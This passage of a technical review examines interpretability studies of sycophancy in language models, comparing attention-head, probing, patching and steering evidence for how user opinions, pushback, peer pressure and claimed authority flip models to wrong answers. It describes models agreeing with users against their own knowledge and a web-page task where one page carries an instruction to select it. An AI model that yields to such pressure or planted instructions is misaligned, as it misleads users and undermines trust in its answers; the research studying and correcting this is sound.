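Chen and colleagues criticize Sun and colleagues for tracing this earlier stage only to a band of layers, not to a compact set of heads. The revised paper largely resolves that objection. It is less clear that the heads respond specifically to persuasive keywords, as the first version proposed. When the selected heads process the text of the promoted option, 29% of their attention to the passage goes to the promoted name and 53% to other words. The name makes up only 5.5% of the passage, so it receives far more than a proportional share. But attention weights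 alone cannot show which of these words change the answer.

A passage can mislead the model without containing the name itself. When Sun and colleagues replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, the passages still misled Llama-3 in 34% of cases, down from 47% with the names.

The last link is between the altered option tokens and the decision heads. In the freezing test described earlier, holding the decision heads' attention weights fixed while patching the option tokens in an early layer removed a substantial part of the patch's effect on the answer. Also freezing a few helper heads in nearby layers generally removed more. Much of the effect therefore passes through the decision heads' attention, but the test doesn't distinguish between changes to the query and changes to the keys, both of which affect attention weights. The altered option tokens could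 change the keys directly, or an intermediate head could first copy information from them to the last token and thereby change the query.

### Correcting the keys

Sun and colleagues also used the mechanism to make models more resistant. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small correction to the keys that each decision head uses:

$$\Delta k_s = B A^\top x_s$$

The matrices *A* and *B* have only two columns each, so the correction can respond to just two directions in a token's vector. The training objective rewarded correct answers under persuasion and penalized changes to the model's answers without it. On questions held out from training, accuracy under persuasion changed as follows:

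| Model | Before | After | Gain in points | Plain decisions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.70% | 75.13% | 21.43 | 95.24% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.61% | 79.91% | 12.30 | 95.74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.81% | 90.08% | 41.27 | 96.43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.38% | 75.13% | 22.75 | 95.24% |

The same training on randomly chosen heads gained less than one point. The correction also worked on types of appeal left out of training. When Sun and colleagues withheld all passages of one type (logical, emotional or credibility-based), accuracy on that type still rose by 8.5 to 45.2 points.

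The side effects were larger on a second task, in which the model chooses the best of four web pages, one of which contains an instruction to select it. A correction trained for that task cut Llama-3's selection of the manipulated page from 84% to 37%. But across the four models, the correction preserved only 68% to 82% of decisions on unmanipulated pages.

These results make the keys a promising place to intervene, but they are weaker evidence about where persuasion acts in the model. A trained correction could change the correct option's key enough to offset a misleading query, even if the passage had not changed the keys.

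### The last token or the option tokens

Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues agree that, later in the process, heads from around layer 17 of a Llama-3 model attend to an option and write its identity at the last token, whether or not anyone is trying to influence the answer. They disagree about why these heads attend to the wrong option. Chen and colleagues attribute this to opinion heads that have already written a signal at the last token, changing what the later heads search for. In Sun and colleagues' account, earlier heads have marked the promoted option's tokens, so the later heads find something different when they attend to the options.

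The attention score makes the difference exact. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the last token's vectors entering a decision head in the plain run and the opinion run, and $k_0$ and $k_1$ the vectors of an option token. With $\delta q = q_1 - q_0$ and $\delta k = k_1 - k_0$, the opinion changes that token's score by

$$\underbrace{\delta q^\top W_{QK}\, k_0}_{\text{changed query}} \;+\; \underbrace{q_0^\top W_{QK}\, \delta k}_{\text{changed key}} \;+\; \underbrace{\delta q^\top W_{QK}\, \delta k}_{\text{both together}}$$

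The early-registration account emphasizes the first term, and Sun and colleagues emphasize the second. The third is the interaction between them.

The changed-query route has a well-studied precedent in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how the model identifies the recipient in a sentence that mentions two people, one of them twice. Certain heads write a signal at the last token that steers later heads away from the repeated name, and the later heads copy the other name. The signal partly encodes the repeated name's position. Inverting only this position information changed the correct name's logit lead over the repeated name from 3.55 to −0.99, so a position signal at the last token can be enough to redirect copying heads.

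When searching for the earlier signal, Chen and colleagues patched heads only at the last token, and Sun and colleagues patched the passage-reading heads only at the option tokens, so neither search could have found the other group's signal. Sun and colleagues did patch the last token in the wider search that identified head 24. Three of the eight highest-scoring heads in Llama-3 were in layers 14 and 15, and each restored 6 to 9 points. In the closely related Llama-3.1, opinion heads are in similar layers, before any answer becomes readable. Persuasive passages may therefore also leave an early signal at the last token.

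Both accounts could be right if the route depends on word order. In the two-turn test by Chen and colleagues, the user's opinion comes after the options, so the option tokens have the same vectors with and without it. The second and third terms are then exactly zero, and the opinion has to reach the decision heads through the query. Largely the same opinion heads act in this test as in the single-turn format, so the last-token route can work without any change to the option vectors. In the prompts used by Sun and colleagues, the passage comes before the options, so both routes are possible.

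The two signals could also be steps in a single process. An early head could mark option (B), and an opinion head could then read the mark and write a reference to (B) at the last token. Patching either site would restore the correct answer, and each group would have found a different step in the same process.

Path patching could separate these possibilities by restoring the decision head's query and keys one at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) sets out separate hypotheses for a head's query, key and value inputs. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) implements both the query and key patches in models that process images and text. Its query patch replaces one head's query vector. Its key patch recomputes that head's attention scores with keys from the other run, leaving the keys unchanged for other heads that share them.

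For sycophantic agreement, the experiment would start with a bare opinion placed before the options and a neutral sentence of the same length in the plain run. Equal length matters because rotary encoding makes queries and keys depend on position. The researcher would then make two restoring patches on the main decision heads:

| Input taken from the plain run | If the last-token signal dominates | If the option-token signal dominates |
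|---|---|---|
| Query only | Most of the correct answer's lead returns | Little returns |
| Keys of the option tokens only | Little returns | Most of the lead returns |

If both signals matter independently, each patch should restore part of the lead. If the mark on the options instead affects the decision heads only through the last token's query, the patches would produce the same results as the last-token account in this table. A researcher could detect this chain by restoring the option tokens' vectors in an early layer and passing on only the resulting change in the decision heads' query. If that recovered the correct answer, the last-token signal would depend on the marked options.

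Running the same patches with the opinion after the options would provide a check, since the key patch should then have no effect. Repeating the patches with persuasive passages in the same position as the bare opinion would show whether an argument acts through the option tokens more than the opinion does.

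## Whether the model still registers the correct answer when it agrees

The user's opinion redirects the retrieval heads, which explains how the wrong letter reaches the output but not what happens to the correct answer. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, concludes that the model detects the user's error and agrees anyway. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the opinion erases the correct answer from the model's representations, while Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure suppresses the features behind correct reasoning. If Pandey is right, developers could monitor the model's internal error signal, though there may be little left to monitor if the opinion erases the answer.

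The three studies measured different things. Pandey looked for a signal that distinguishes false claims from true ones. Joswin and colleagues looked for the letter of the correct answer at the last token. Kumarappan and Mujoo looked for features that change under pressure. More than one of their conclusions could be true, because a model could represent that the user is wrong in one place while holding only the user's answer in another.

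### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey compared two tasks in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, the user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" The stated answer is wrong in half of the prompts. In the second task, which uses different questions and has no user opinion, the model judges whether a statement is true or false.

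To find the heads that matter in each task, Pandey averaged each head's output at the last token over the false claims and over the true ones, then measured the length of the difference:

$$w_h = \big\lVert W_O^{(h)}\,\big(\bar v_h^{\,\text{false}} - \bar v_h^{\,\text{true}}\big) \big\rVert$$

Here $\bar v_h$ is the average of the vectors that head *h* collects from the tokens it attends to, and $W_O^{(h)}$ converts this average into what the head adds to the residual stream. This write norm is large when a head's output is consistently different after false claims. It has no sign, so it does not show whether the head pushes the model towards agreement or away from it.

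For a model with *N* heads, Pandey took the top √*N* from each ranking. Two unrelated lists of that length would share about one head. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two lists of 32 heads share 21. The shared fraction ranged from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%. It also stayed high in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after retraining made the model far less sycophantic.

Heads that are active in almost any task can explain only part of this overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, the lists shared 13 of 15 heads when the comparison task required judging correctness, but only 5 of 15 when Pandey removed that requirement.

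Pandey also ranked the heads in three of the smaller models by patching, which measures their effect on the answer, and the results were less uniform. The top-15 lists for the two tasks shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. That is still well above the 0.2 expected by chance, but a much weaker result than 21 of 32. Many of the heads in Llama that write something different after a false claim may therefore have little influence on the reply.

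Path patching provides the most detailed evidence of sharing. Pandey measured how much each connection between two heads, or between a head and the output, contributed to the model treating false claims differently from true ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the contributions in the two tasks correlated at 0.993 across 275 connections. When Pandey added a third task, in which the prompt told the model to lie, all the correlations were above 0.97. Phi-4, from a different developer, gave correlations of 0.988 to 0.995. In these two models, the same connections clearly account for much of the difference in treatment in both tasks, although a few very strong connections can raise such correlations.

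Some sharing is unsurprising, because a user who asks "Am I correct?" is asking the model to judge a statement, as in the true-or-false task. In the other studies' multiple-choice prompts, the model has to pick an option without being asked to assess the user's claim, so it may not assess it at all.

### Silencing the shared heads

Pandey tested what the shared heads do by setting their output to zero. In Gemma-2-2B, agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false task went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge.

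The rise in agreement when the heads are silenced is strong evidence that they help Gemma-2-2B resist a wrong opinion, but weaker evidence that the model registers an error when it agrees. Before the intervention, the model rejected 72% of the wrong opinions, and most of the rise must come from those cases. The claim that it "registers the error and agrees anyway" concerns the other 28%, where the model already agreed and silencing the heads could hardly raise agreement further.

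The unchanged accuracy also casts some doubt on the idea that these heads detect falsehood. If the model relied on them to tell true statements from false ones, silencing them should have lowered its accuracy. They may instead carry a judgement made elsewhere in the model to the reply, so that silencing them stops that judgement from affecting the reply. A simpler possibility is that silencing them makes the model more likely to agree with any user, right or wrong. The stable true-or-false score counts somewhat against this, but a better test would be how often the model agrees with correct opinions when the heads are silenced, which Pandey does not report.

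Results from other models vary in size and, in one case, direction. The table shows how zeroing the shared heads changed Pandey's logit difference for the reply, compared with zeroing random heads with equally large output matrices. Agreement rose in Gemma-2-2B, where the change was positive, and fell in Qwen3-8B, where it was negative.

| Model | Shared heads | Matched random heads |
|---|---|---|
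| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |

In Mistral-7B, the shared heads barely outperform random ones. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered the rate of agreement by 61 percentage points, but it should have raised the rate if their main role were to signal that the user is wrong. At 70 billion parameters, replacing the heads' outputs with averages had no clear effect on agreement.

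Qwen3-8B nevertheless seems to provide the best evidence for Pandey's main claim, because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set. Pandey trained a probe on the model's last token to distinguish prompts with wrong opinions from prompts with right ones, then tested the probe on plain true and false statements. The probe scored 0.85 at separating them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's internal state therefore distinguished wrong opinions from right ones, even though its replies apparently did not.

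Qwen3-8B's 100% agreement score may not show that it agreed with anything, because the single token from which Pandey read each reply may not have captured the model's answer. The model also scored exactly 50% on the true-or-false task, both before and after the silencing. A model that began every reply with the same word would score 100% on agreement and, with equal numbers of true and false statements, 50% on accuracy.

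Pandey also used the logit lens to look for a correct answer that the model later overrides. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the difference between the prompts on which the model resisted and those on which it agreed peaked before the final layer. In Llama-3.1-70B, it grew until the end. Pandey interprets the earlier peak as the model first settling on the correct answer. But a peak only shows where the two groups of prompts differed most, so it could occur even if the model never favoured the correct answer on the prompts where it agreed.

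A model that agrees with a user without believing them should answer differently when the user can't see the reply. In behavioural tests, Shapira and colleagues found little such difference in frontier models, which suggests that these models were not suppressing a known answer to please the user.

When a user objected to an answer and named an alternative, most of the assistant-tuned models that Yao and colleagues studied gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that weighed the objection against its own knowledge should defend its firm answers more often. This result would make sense if models tend to follow a named answer without weighing it, whoever reads the reply. They could do that without noticing the user's error.

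### Truth heads and opinion heads

Chen and colleagues object that Pandey found the heads by contrasting wrong opinions with right ones, so they probably reflect truthfulness and not the opinion itself. A simplified description of a head's output shows why the contrast matters. Let *b* be what the head writes in the plain run, *p* its response to the presence of any opinion, *r* a reference to the answer the user stated, and *e* its response to that answer being wrong. Then

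$$o_{\text{plain}} = b, \qquad o_{\text{right}} = b + p + r_{\text{correct}}, \qquad o_{\text{wrong}} = b + p + r_{\text{stated}} + e$$

Pandey subtracts $o_{\text{right}}$ from $o_{\text{wrong}}$, which cancels the response *p* exactly, and averages over many questions. The references point to a different answer in each question, so they largely cancel in the average, leaving *e*. A head that carried the user's choice perfectly but responded no differently to wrong choices would have a write norm near zero. Chen and colleagues subtract $o_{\text{plain}}$ instead, which leaves $p + r_{\text{stated}} + e$ for each question.

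Silencing Pandey's shared heads usually raises agreement, while silencing opinion heads lowers it. Both findings can hold if the opinion heads carry the user's choice and the shared heads help the model reject it. The selection methods would separate two such groups. Chen and colleagues chose the early heads whose restoring patches did most to bring back the correct answer. Patching a head that opposes a wrong opinion would remove that opposition and make the correct answer less likely, so the head would rank near the bottom.

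Chen and colleagues found early heads with such negative effects. When the user rejected the model's first answer and named another, patching these heads from the first turn lowered the correct answer's lead. It is not known whether they are among Pandey's shared heads, but both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, so their lists of heads would be easy to compare. Some of the shared heads may well be opinion heads in Qwen3-8B, where silencing them reduced agreement.

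### Probes that fall below chance

Joswin and colleagues trained two kinds of probe, one linear and one a small neural network, to read the correct letter from the last token's residual stream in plain runs. They applied these probes, without retraining, to runs in which a physician endorsed a wrong answer. On questions where the hint had flipped Gemma-2-9B's answer, the accuracy of both kinds fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 around the layer where the hinted letter overtakes the correct one. Guessing among four letters would score 0.25. On questions where the model resisted the hint, the probes remained almost perfectly accurate. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

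Joswin and colleagues infer that the hint erased the correct answer. They argue that the more flexible neural network should still have found it if the hint had only changed the answer's form.

An accuracy of 0.05 is too low for simple erasure. Suppose that $u_{\text{correct}}$ and $u_{\text{stated}}$ are the parts of the last token's vector that encode the two letters. If the hint removed only the first, the probe would have nothing to go on and would score about 0.25. To be wrong 95% of the time, it must find another letter encoded where it expects the correct one:

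$$h_{\text{hint}} \approx h_{\text{plain}} - u_{\text{correct}} + u_{\text{stated}}$$

Joswin and colleagues note that the vector now encodes the hinted answer in the form the probe was trained to read. This shows that the hinted answer has displaced the correct one in that form. An ordinary explanation is that a model about to output B should encode B at the last token. On questions the model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to produce, so a high score in the plain run cannot show which of the two the probe detects. The collapse in the score on flipped questions suggests that the probe mostly detects the letter the model is about to produce.

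The neural network's failure does not rule out a second copy of the correct answer in another form. Joswin and colleagues trained it only on plain runs, where the usual form was enough to reach over 90% accuracy. Training therefore did little to make it recognize any other form, and nothing to make it recognize a form that appears only when an opinion is present.

The hint also cannot erase the correct answer everywhere, because in these prompts it comes after the question and the options, so the vectors at those tokens are identical in the two runs. Wong and colleagues could read Qwen3-8B's choice at the line break after the last option. If that also holds for medical questions, the model's original choice is still readable there after the hint changes its answer.

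One of Joswin and colleagues' own examples fits this explanation better than erasure. They asked Gemma-2-9B to reason in writing about the urine of a patient with untreated diabetes. With and without the physician's hint, it correctly predicted low pH, low bicarbonate and high ammonium. Under the hint, it then contradicted its reasoning by choosing an option that listed high bicarbonate. The facts were still available to the model, but it matched them to the wrong option.

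Other examples show more damage to the reasoning. Qwen3-8B reinterpreted a caramel-like odour as a sign of a different disease that fitted the hinted treatment. Llama-3.1-8B stopped using the definition that had led it to the correct answer. Joswin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each pattern is.

A probe trained on opinion runs would be a better test of whether the last token retains the correct answer. Chen and colleagues trained their probes this way and found little sign of the correct answer in the opinion heads. Because the correct letter is never the stated one, a probe that detects only the stated letter can still be right a third of the time by excluding that letter. A baseline from shuffled labels would be closer to a quarter, so a score slightly above it would not show that the last token retains the correct answer. The probes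 also cover only selected heads, and other components could carry the answer.

### Features suppressed under pressure from simulated peers

Kumarappan and Mujoo studied pressure from other models rather than from a user's opinion. They used 400 humanities questions for which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8. For each question, they chose one wrong answer in advance and had three other models write short arguments for it. They placed these arguments after the options in the prompt, attributed them to named models, and added that all three models agreed.

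This moved 75.75% of the questions to the wrong answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo counted a question as moved if the last token's vector at layer 25 was closer to the average for the promoted letter than to the average for the correct one, so the percentage is not a direct count of the letters the model produced. Their audit suggests that roughly one in five of the arguments accidentally supported the correct answer. Without those questions, the figure was 85%.

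Kumarappan and Mujoo also patched the attention output and the MLP output separately at each layer from 14 to 18, the window where their restoring patches take effect. Patching only the attention output restored 23 percentage points at layer 14 and about 55 at layer 17, while patching only the MLP output never restored a measurable amount. Mistral-7B shows the same pattern in the same window. Attention heads therefore seem to bring in the peers' answer in these layers.

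Probes trained on plain runs also fell below chance in this study. At the final layer their accuracy was 18.75% with the three peers and 1.5% when the prompt presented the peers' arguments as the model's own earlier replies. When a single user insisted on the wrong answer, it was 35.5%, which is above chance. This does not mean that the correct answer survived better under pressure from a single user. If *f* is the share of questions that flipped, the overall accuracy is

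$$a = (1 - f)\,a_{\text{resisted}} + f\,a_{\text{flipped}}$$

The user's insistence changed the model's answer on 44% of the questions. If the probe were perfect on the rest and scored 5% on the changed ones, as in Joswin and colleagues' study, its overall accuracy would be 58%. The observed accuracy was lower, at 35.5%, so it is not evidence that the probe could still read the correct answer where the model gave in.

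The argument for suppression relies mainly on two interventions. In the first, Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. At layer 19, they picked the 100 features that the pressure changed most and reset them to their averages from plain runs. The table gives the effects on 50 questions in percentage points. The baseline is a run in which the vector passes through the autoencoder with no features changed, because that step alone lowers the promoted answer's probability by 9.4 points.

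| Features reset | Promoted answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Those that rose under pressure | −2.3 | +0.3 |
| Those that fell under pressure | −15.6 | +1.8 |
| Both | −21.9 | +3.5 |

Resetting the features that fell had much more effect than resetting those that rose. Most of the features that consistently fell respond to humanities content in plain runs. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure works mainly by suppressing features of normal reasoning rather than by activating a dedicated sycophancy circuit.

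The second intervention, which subtracts an average direction at layer 25 as described earlier, also lowered the promoted answer's probability much more than it raised the correct answer's.

The asymmetry between falling and rising features is informative but limited, because it was measured at layer 19, after the layers where the pressure takes effect. By then, the retrieval heads have started to write the wrong answer, and features linked to the correct one may have fallen as a result. At least four of the falling features also track which letter is correct, so they would fall whenever another letter displaced it. The results are still compatible with opinion heads, since features that signal the peers' opinion could rise and influence the answer at layers 12 to 16, then have little further effect by layer 19.

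When Kumarappan and Mujoo reset both groups of features, the promoted answer lost 21.9 points and the correct answer gained 3.5, less than the 7.3 it would have gained from an equal split among the three other letters. This small recovery is also hard to reconcile with pressure simply suppressing the correct answer, because removing the pressure should then help that answer most. At layer 19, the last token apparently held little information favouring the correct answer over the remaining wrong ones.

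This inference is also limited because the reset uses averages over many questions. An average feature value contains almost no information about whether A or D is correct for a given question, so even a successful reset could not supply it. A fairer test would set each feature to its value in the plain run of the same question. If the falling features carry the correct answer, its probability should then recover much more.

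A dissenting peer restores the correct answer far more effectively. When one of the three peers argued for it, the share of moved questions fell from 75.75% to 5.25%, and a peer who named it without giving reasons had nearly as much effect. The damage is therefore easy to prevent, but the dissenter supplies the correct letter, so the result doesn't show that the model had retained it.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) indirectly supports suppression in four models that reason in writing before they answer. Probes detected, with 74% to 85% accuracy, the sentences in which the models committed to a user's wrong suggestion, and these sentences were more distinctive than correct reasoning. The paper suggests that to agree, a model must actively suppress correct knowledge, which leaves a trace. But the trace could equally come from the prominence of the user's answer, whether or not the model still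 represents the correct one.

### Measurements that would separate the accounts

Probing the last token alone cannot distinguish between these accounts, since under all of them that token should encode the user's answer shortly before the model gives it. Probing the option tokens is more informative, but only if the opinion comes before the options. An opinion that comes afterwards cannot change the option tokens' vectors, so a probe there would succeed whatever the mechanism. When the opinion comes first, Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that the promoted option's tokens acquire a stronger signal. It is still unclear whether this signal replaces the one on the correct option or exists alongside it.

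A suitable experiment would use only questions that the model answers correctly in the plain run and wrongly in the opinion run. The correct answer and the model's answer differ on these questions, so a probe that detected only the model's answer would not be scored as correct. New probes trained on the opinion runs could also detect the correct answer if the model represents it differently in those runs. Because a probe could gain accuracy by ruling out the letter stated in the opinion, the researcher could train a separate last-token probe for each stated letter and compare its accuracy with a chance level of one third, since three letters remain.

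| Probe on flipped questions | Error registered | Answer erased everywhere | Answer suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option is correct, at the option tokens | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Which of the three other letters is correct, at the last token | May succeed or fail | Fails | Succeeds, but less well than in the plain run |
| Whether the stated answer is wrong, at any token after the opinion | Succeeds | Fails | May succeed or fail |

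The last probe also needs prompts in which the user states the correct answer, to compare with those in which the user is wrong. The model should agree in both cases, because otherwise the probe could learn to predict whether the reply will be yes or no rather than whether the user is mistaken. Pandey found that in Gemma-2-2B the top shared heads attend to mostly the same tokens after wrong and right opinions, including punctuation and the words of "Am I correct?" The information the heads collect must therefore already differ at those earlier tokens, so they are a good place to look for an error signal.

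A successful probe would not show that the model uses the information. To test that, the researcher would have to remove the signal on the flipped questions and measure the logit difference between the user's answer and the correct one. Counting flips could not detect a further change, because the model's answers to these questions are already wrong. If the signal opposes the user's opinion without overcoming it, removing the signal should increase the logit difference in favor of the user's answer. If the difference stays the same, the signal is probably not influencing the reply.

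## Whether different forms of pressure act through the same components

Most of the evidence so far comes from prompts in which someone names a wrong answer. Users also express doubt without naming an answer, claim expertise, or report that others agree with them. If these forms of pressure all act through the same attention heads, one intervention might work against all of them. If not, an intervention that stops a model from agreeing with "I believe the answer is (B)" may not stop it from changing its answer after "Are you sure?"

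### Pushback that names no answer

Chen and colleagues compared two conversations that differ only in whether the user names an answer. In both, the model first answers correctly and the user says "I don't think that's right," then either proposes a wrong option or asks "Are you sure?" For each conversation, they patched one attention head at a time from the first turn into the second.

The effects of the early heads in the two conversations correlated at only 0.27, and the two lists of the ten strongest heads had four in common. By comparison, when the user named an answer in both a single-turn and a two-turn prompt, the correlation was 0.73 and the lists shared eight heads. Whether the user names an answer therefore matters more than the number of turns. Four shared heads is still far more than the 0.2 expected by chance, so the two mechanisms overlap. The pattern is similar in Mistral-7B.

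Some of the early heads have opposite effects in the two conversations. Restoring their first-turn output makes the correct answer less likely when the user names an alternative, but more likely after pushback. Probes show that several of these heads strongly encode the correct answer in the second turn. Chen and colleagues conclude that they suppress the model's original answer, so the model chooses another.

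The patches are good evidence that these heads contribute to the change of answer, but the probes are weaker evidence of how they do so. By the second turn, the prompt contains the model's first answer, which on these questions is always the correct one. A head that only attends to that answer would encode it, regardless of how later layers use it. The reversal fits this simpler role, because later layers might use a record of the first answer to favor that answer when the user names a rival, and to avoid it when the user only expresses doubt.

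A rise in the logit difference is also ambiguous, because the correct answer's score could have gone up or the new answer's score could have gone down. Only a rise in the correct answer's score would point to suppression, so the two scores should be reported separately. Ablating the heads during pushback would show whether the model then keeps its answer. Testing questions that the model first answers wrongly would show whether the heads encode the correct answer or just the first one.

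The result comes from two models, Mistral and Llama. Pushback changed Gemma-2-9B's answer on just 0.8% of eligible questions, which left 12 usable examples, too few to study individual heads. The rate was 10.7% in Mistral and 38.6% in Llama. Llama changed its answer less often after a single-turn opinion (32.8%), even though each answer had three chances to flip in that test and only one under pushback.

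### Steering against pushback

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of pushback in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models wrote their own answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. After being told "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%.

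Genadi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish cases where the model gave in from cases where it held firm. In Gemma, accuracy reached 99.6% in the residual stream and 97.3% in the MLP layers. Among individual attention heads, only a small group did well, mostly in the middle layers. They then steered the models by adding a multiple of each probe's direction *w* to the activation it had read:

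$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here *α* sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from giving in. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after pushback.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
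| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, MLP layers | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering the attention heads worked best in both models. The residual stream probe was almost perfectly accurate, yet steering along its direction had no useful effect in Gemma, so high probe accuracy is weak evidence that a direction causes the behavior. Small differences may not be meaningful, since random directions raised Gemma's rate by 4 points and lowered Llama's by 9. The benefit varied across other question sets. On MMLU, steering lowered Gemma's rate from 52.0% to 44.4%, and Llama's from 63.9% to 58.8%, which was no better than the system prompt. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemma's rate fell by less than one point.

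The steering raised the accuracy of Gemma's second answers from 42.6% to 53.6%. Combined with the rates above, these figures show that more than half of the gain came from questions that Gemma first answered wrongly and then corrected. In Llama, the whole gain came from the model keeping more of its correct answers. The same procedure may therefore have found somewhat different things in the two models.

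To see what the selected heads respond to, Genadi and colleagues compared the attention patterns of the 32 Gemma heads with the most accurate probes and the 32 with the least accurate. The first group concentrated on the user's doubt and on the model's own apology, such as "You are absolutely right". But this attention comes from the tokens of the reply, so part of it occurs after the model has begun to give in. An apology also doesn't always mean that the model will change its answer. In one example, the steered model still apologized but then repeated its correct answer.

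These heads and the pushback heads in Chen and colleagues' study may do different jobs. One group could detect the user's doubt while the other retrieves the first answer. The two studies also selected heads differently. Genadi and colleagues looked for heads that distinguish cases where the model gives in from cases where it holds firm after the same pushback, while Chen and colleagues looked for heads whose change between turns affects the answer. Running both methods on one model would show whether they find the same heads.

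Resisting pushback also seems partly separate from the ability to tell whether an answer is true. Genadi and colleagues compared their directions in Gemma-3-4B with "truthful" directions, which earlier researchers had found by contrasting true and false answers. The average cosine similarity was −0.22. The two lists of 32 heads shared about ten, compared with about four expected by chance among the model's 272 heads. Steering along the truthful directions improved both first and second answers but did not change how often the model gave in.

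Pandey found much more overlap between sycophancy and truth judgements than Genadi and colleagues did, with a median of 67% across models. At least part of this difference comes from what each study compared. Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones, which differ in truth, whereas Genadi and colleagues compared two reactions to the same words of doubt.

### Claimed authority

Studies disagree about how much a speaker's expertise matters. Wang and colleagues report that describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced practitioner changed agreement by at most 4.4% in any model. Joswin and colleagues found that a hint from a board-certified physician cut Llama's accuracy to 15% on questions it could otherwise answer, while the same hint from a first-year medical student had little effect.

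Wang and colleagues' results are less uniform than their summary suggests. In their appendix, agreement varies across expertise levels by 7.2 points in Pythia and 4.5 in Qwen. More importantly, they tested opinions in the third person, such as "A researcher in quantum computing... and they believe", and expertise did matter for these in all four assistant-tuned models. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the wrong opinion.

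| Model | First person, beginner | First person, advanced | Third person, beginner | Third person, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |

The models agree with self-described beginners as often as with self-described experts, or slightly more often. When the prompt attributes the opinion to someone else, they agree clearly more often if that person is an expert. Wang and colleagues report that first-person opinions produce 13.6% more agreement on average than third-person ones, but the gap depends on expertise. In Llama, it is 25 points for a beginner and 10 for an expert.

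Grammatical person explains part of the conflict, because Joswin and colleagues' hints were all in the third person. But it can't explain the strength of the physician's hint, since the third person lowers agreement overall.

The studies also differ in where they place the hint. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, while Joswin and colleagues put it after the options. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) tested both positions with prompts where a fictitious expert asserts a wrong answer. They report that moving the claim from before the question to after it raised agreement by 2.6 to 9.9 points in five 8-billion-parameter models.

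This comparison may not have moved the question. The appendix lists the question first in both versions, and only the expert's claim and biography change places. If the appendix is right, the experiment measured the effect of putting the claim closer to the answer. Either way, the shift is small compared with the physician's effect. Every expert in the study had similar standing, so the results can't show whether order makes standing matter more.

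The effect also occurs without medical content. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models using the same form of hint for algebra, law and medicine. On law exam questions, a wrong hint from an undergraduate law student lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy by 15 points, and one from a senior legal counsel lowered it by 40. The algebra results are harder to use because many models were close to guessing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 22% without a hint, and a professor's endorsement raised this by 3 points whether the professor was right or wrong.

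Even in medicine, the effect is closer to a sudden jump than a steady increase. In a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, wrong hints lowered accuracy by 2 points when they came from a first-year student, 3 from a third-year student, 9 from a chief resident and 36 from a board-certified physician.

That jump supports one of Joswin and colleagues' explanations, that models respond more to recognized titles than to descriptions of competence. Wang and colleagues instead used labels such as "Novice" and "Capable" with generic descriptions such as "able to work independently on common tasks". Joswin and colleagues add that these labels often did not match the question's subject, although Wang and colleagues do not describe their templates clearly enough to confirm this. Grammatical person and recognized titles are the best-supported explanations, given the third-person results and the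 jump at "board-certified". A study that varied both, along with word order, in one model could measure how much each contributes.

### How authority reaches the answer

Wang and colleagues argue that expertise has no effect because models do not encode it. They projected Llama's final-layer vectors onto the vectors' main directions of variation and averaged the results for each kind of prompt. The averages for the three expertise levels had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997 with each other, and −0.96 to −0.998 with the average for a bare opinion.

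This pattern can arise even if the model encodes expertise well. The projection centres the data, so if the groups are of equal size, their averages sum to zero:

$$c_{\text{bare}} = -(c_{\text{beginner}} + c_{\text{intermediate}} + c_{\text{advanced}})$$

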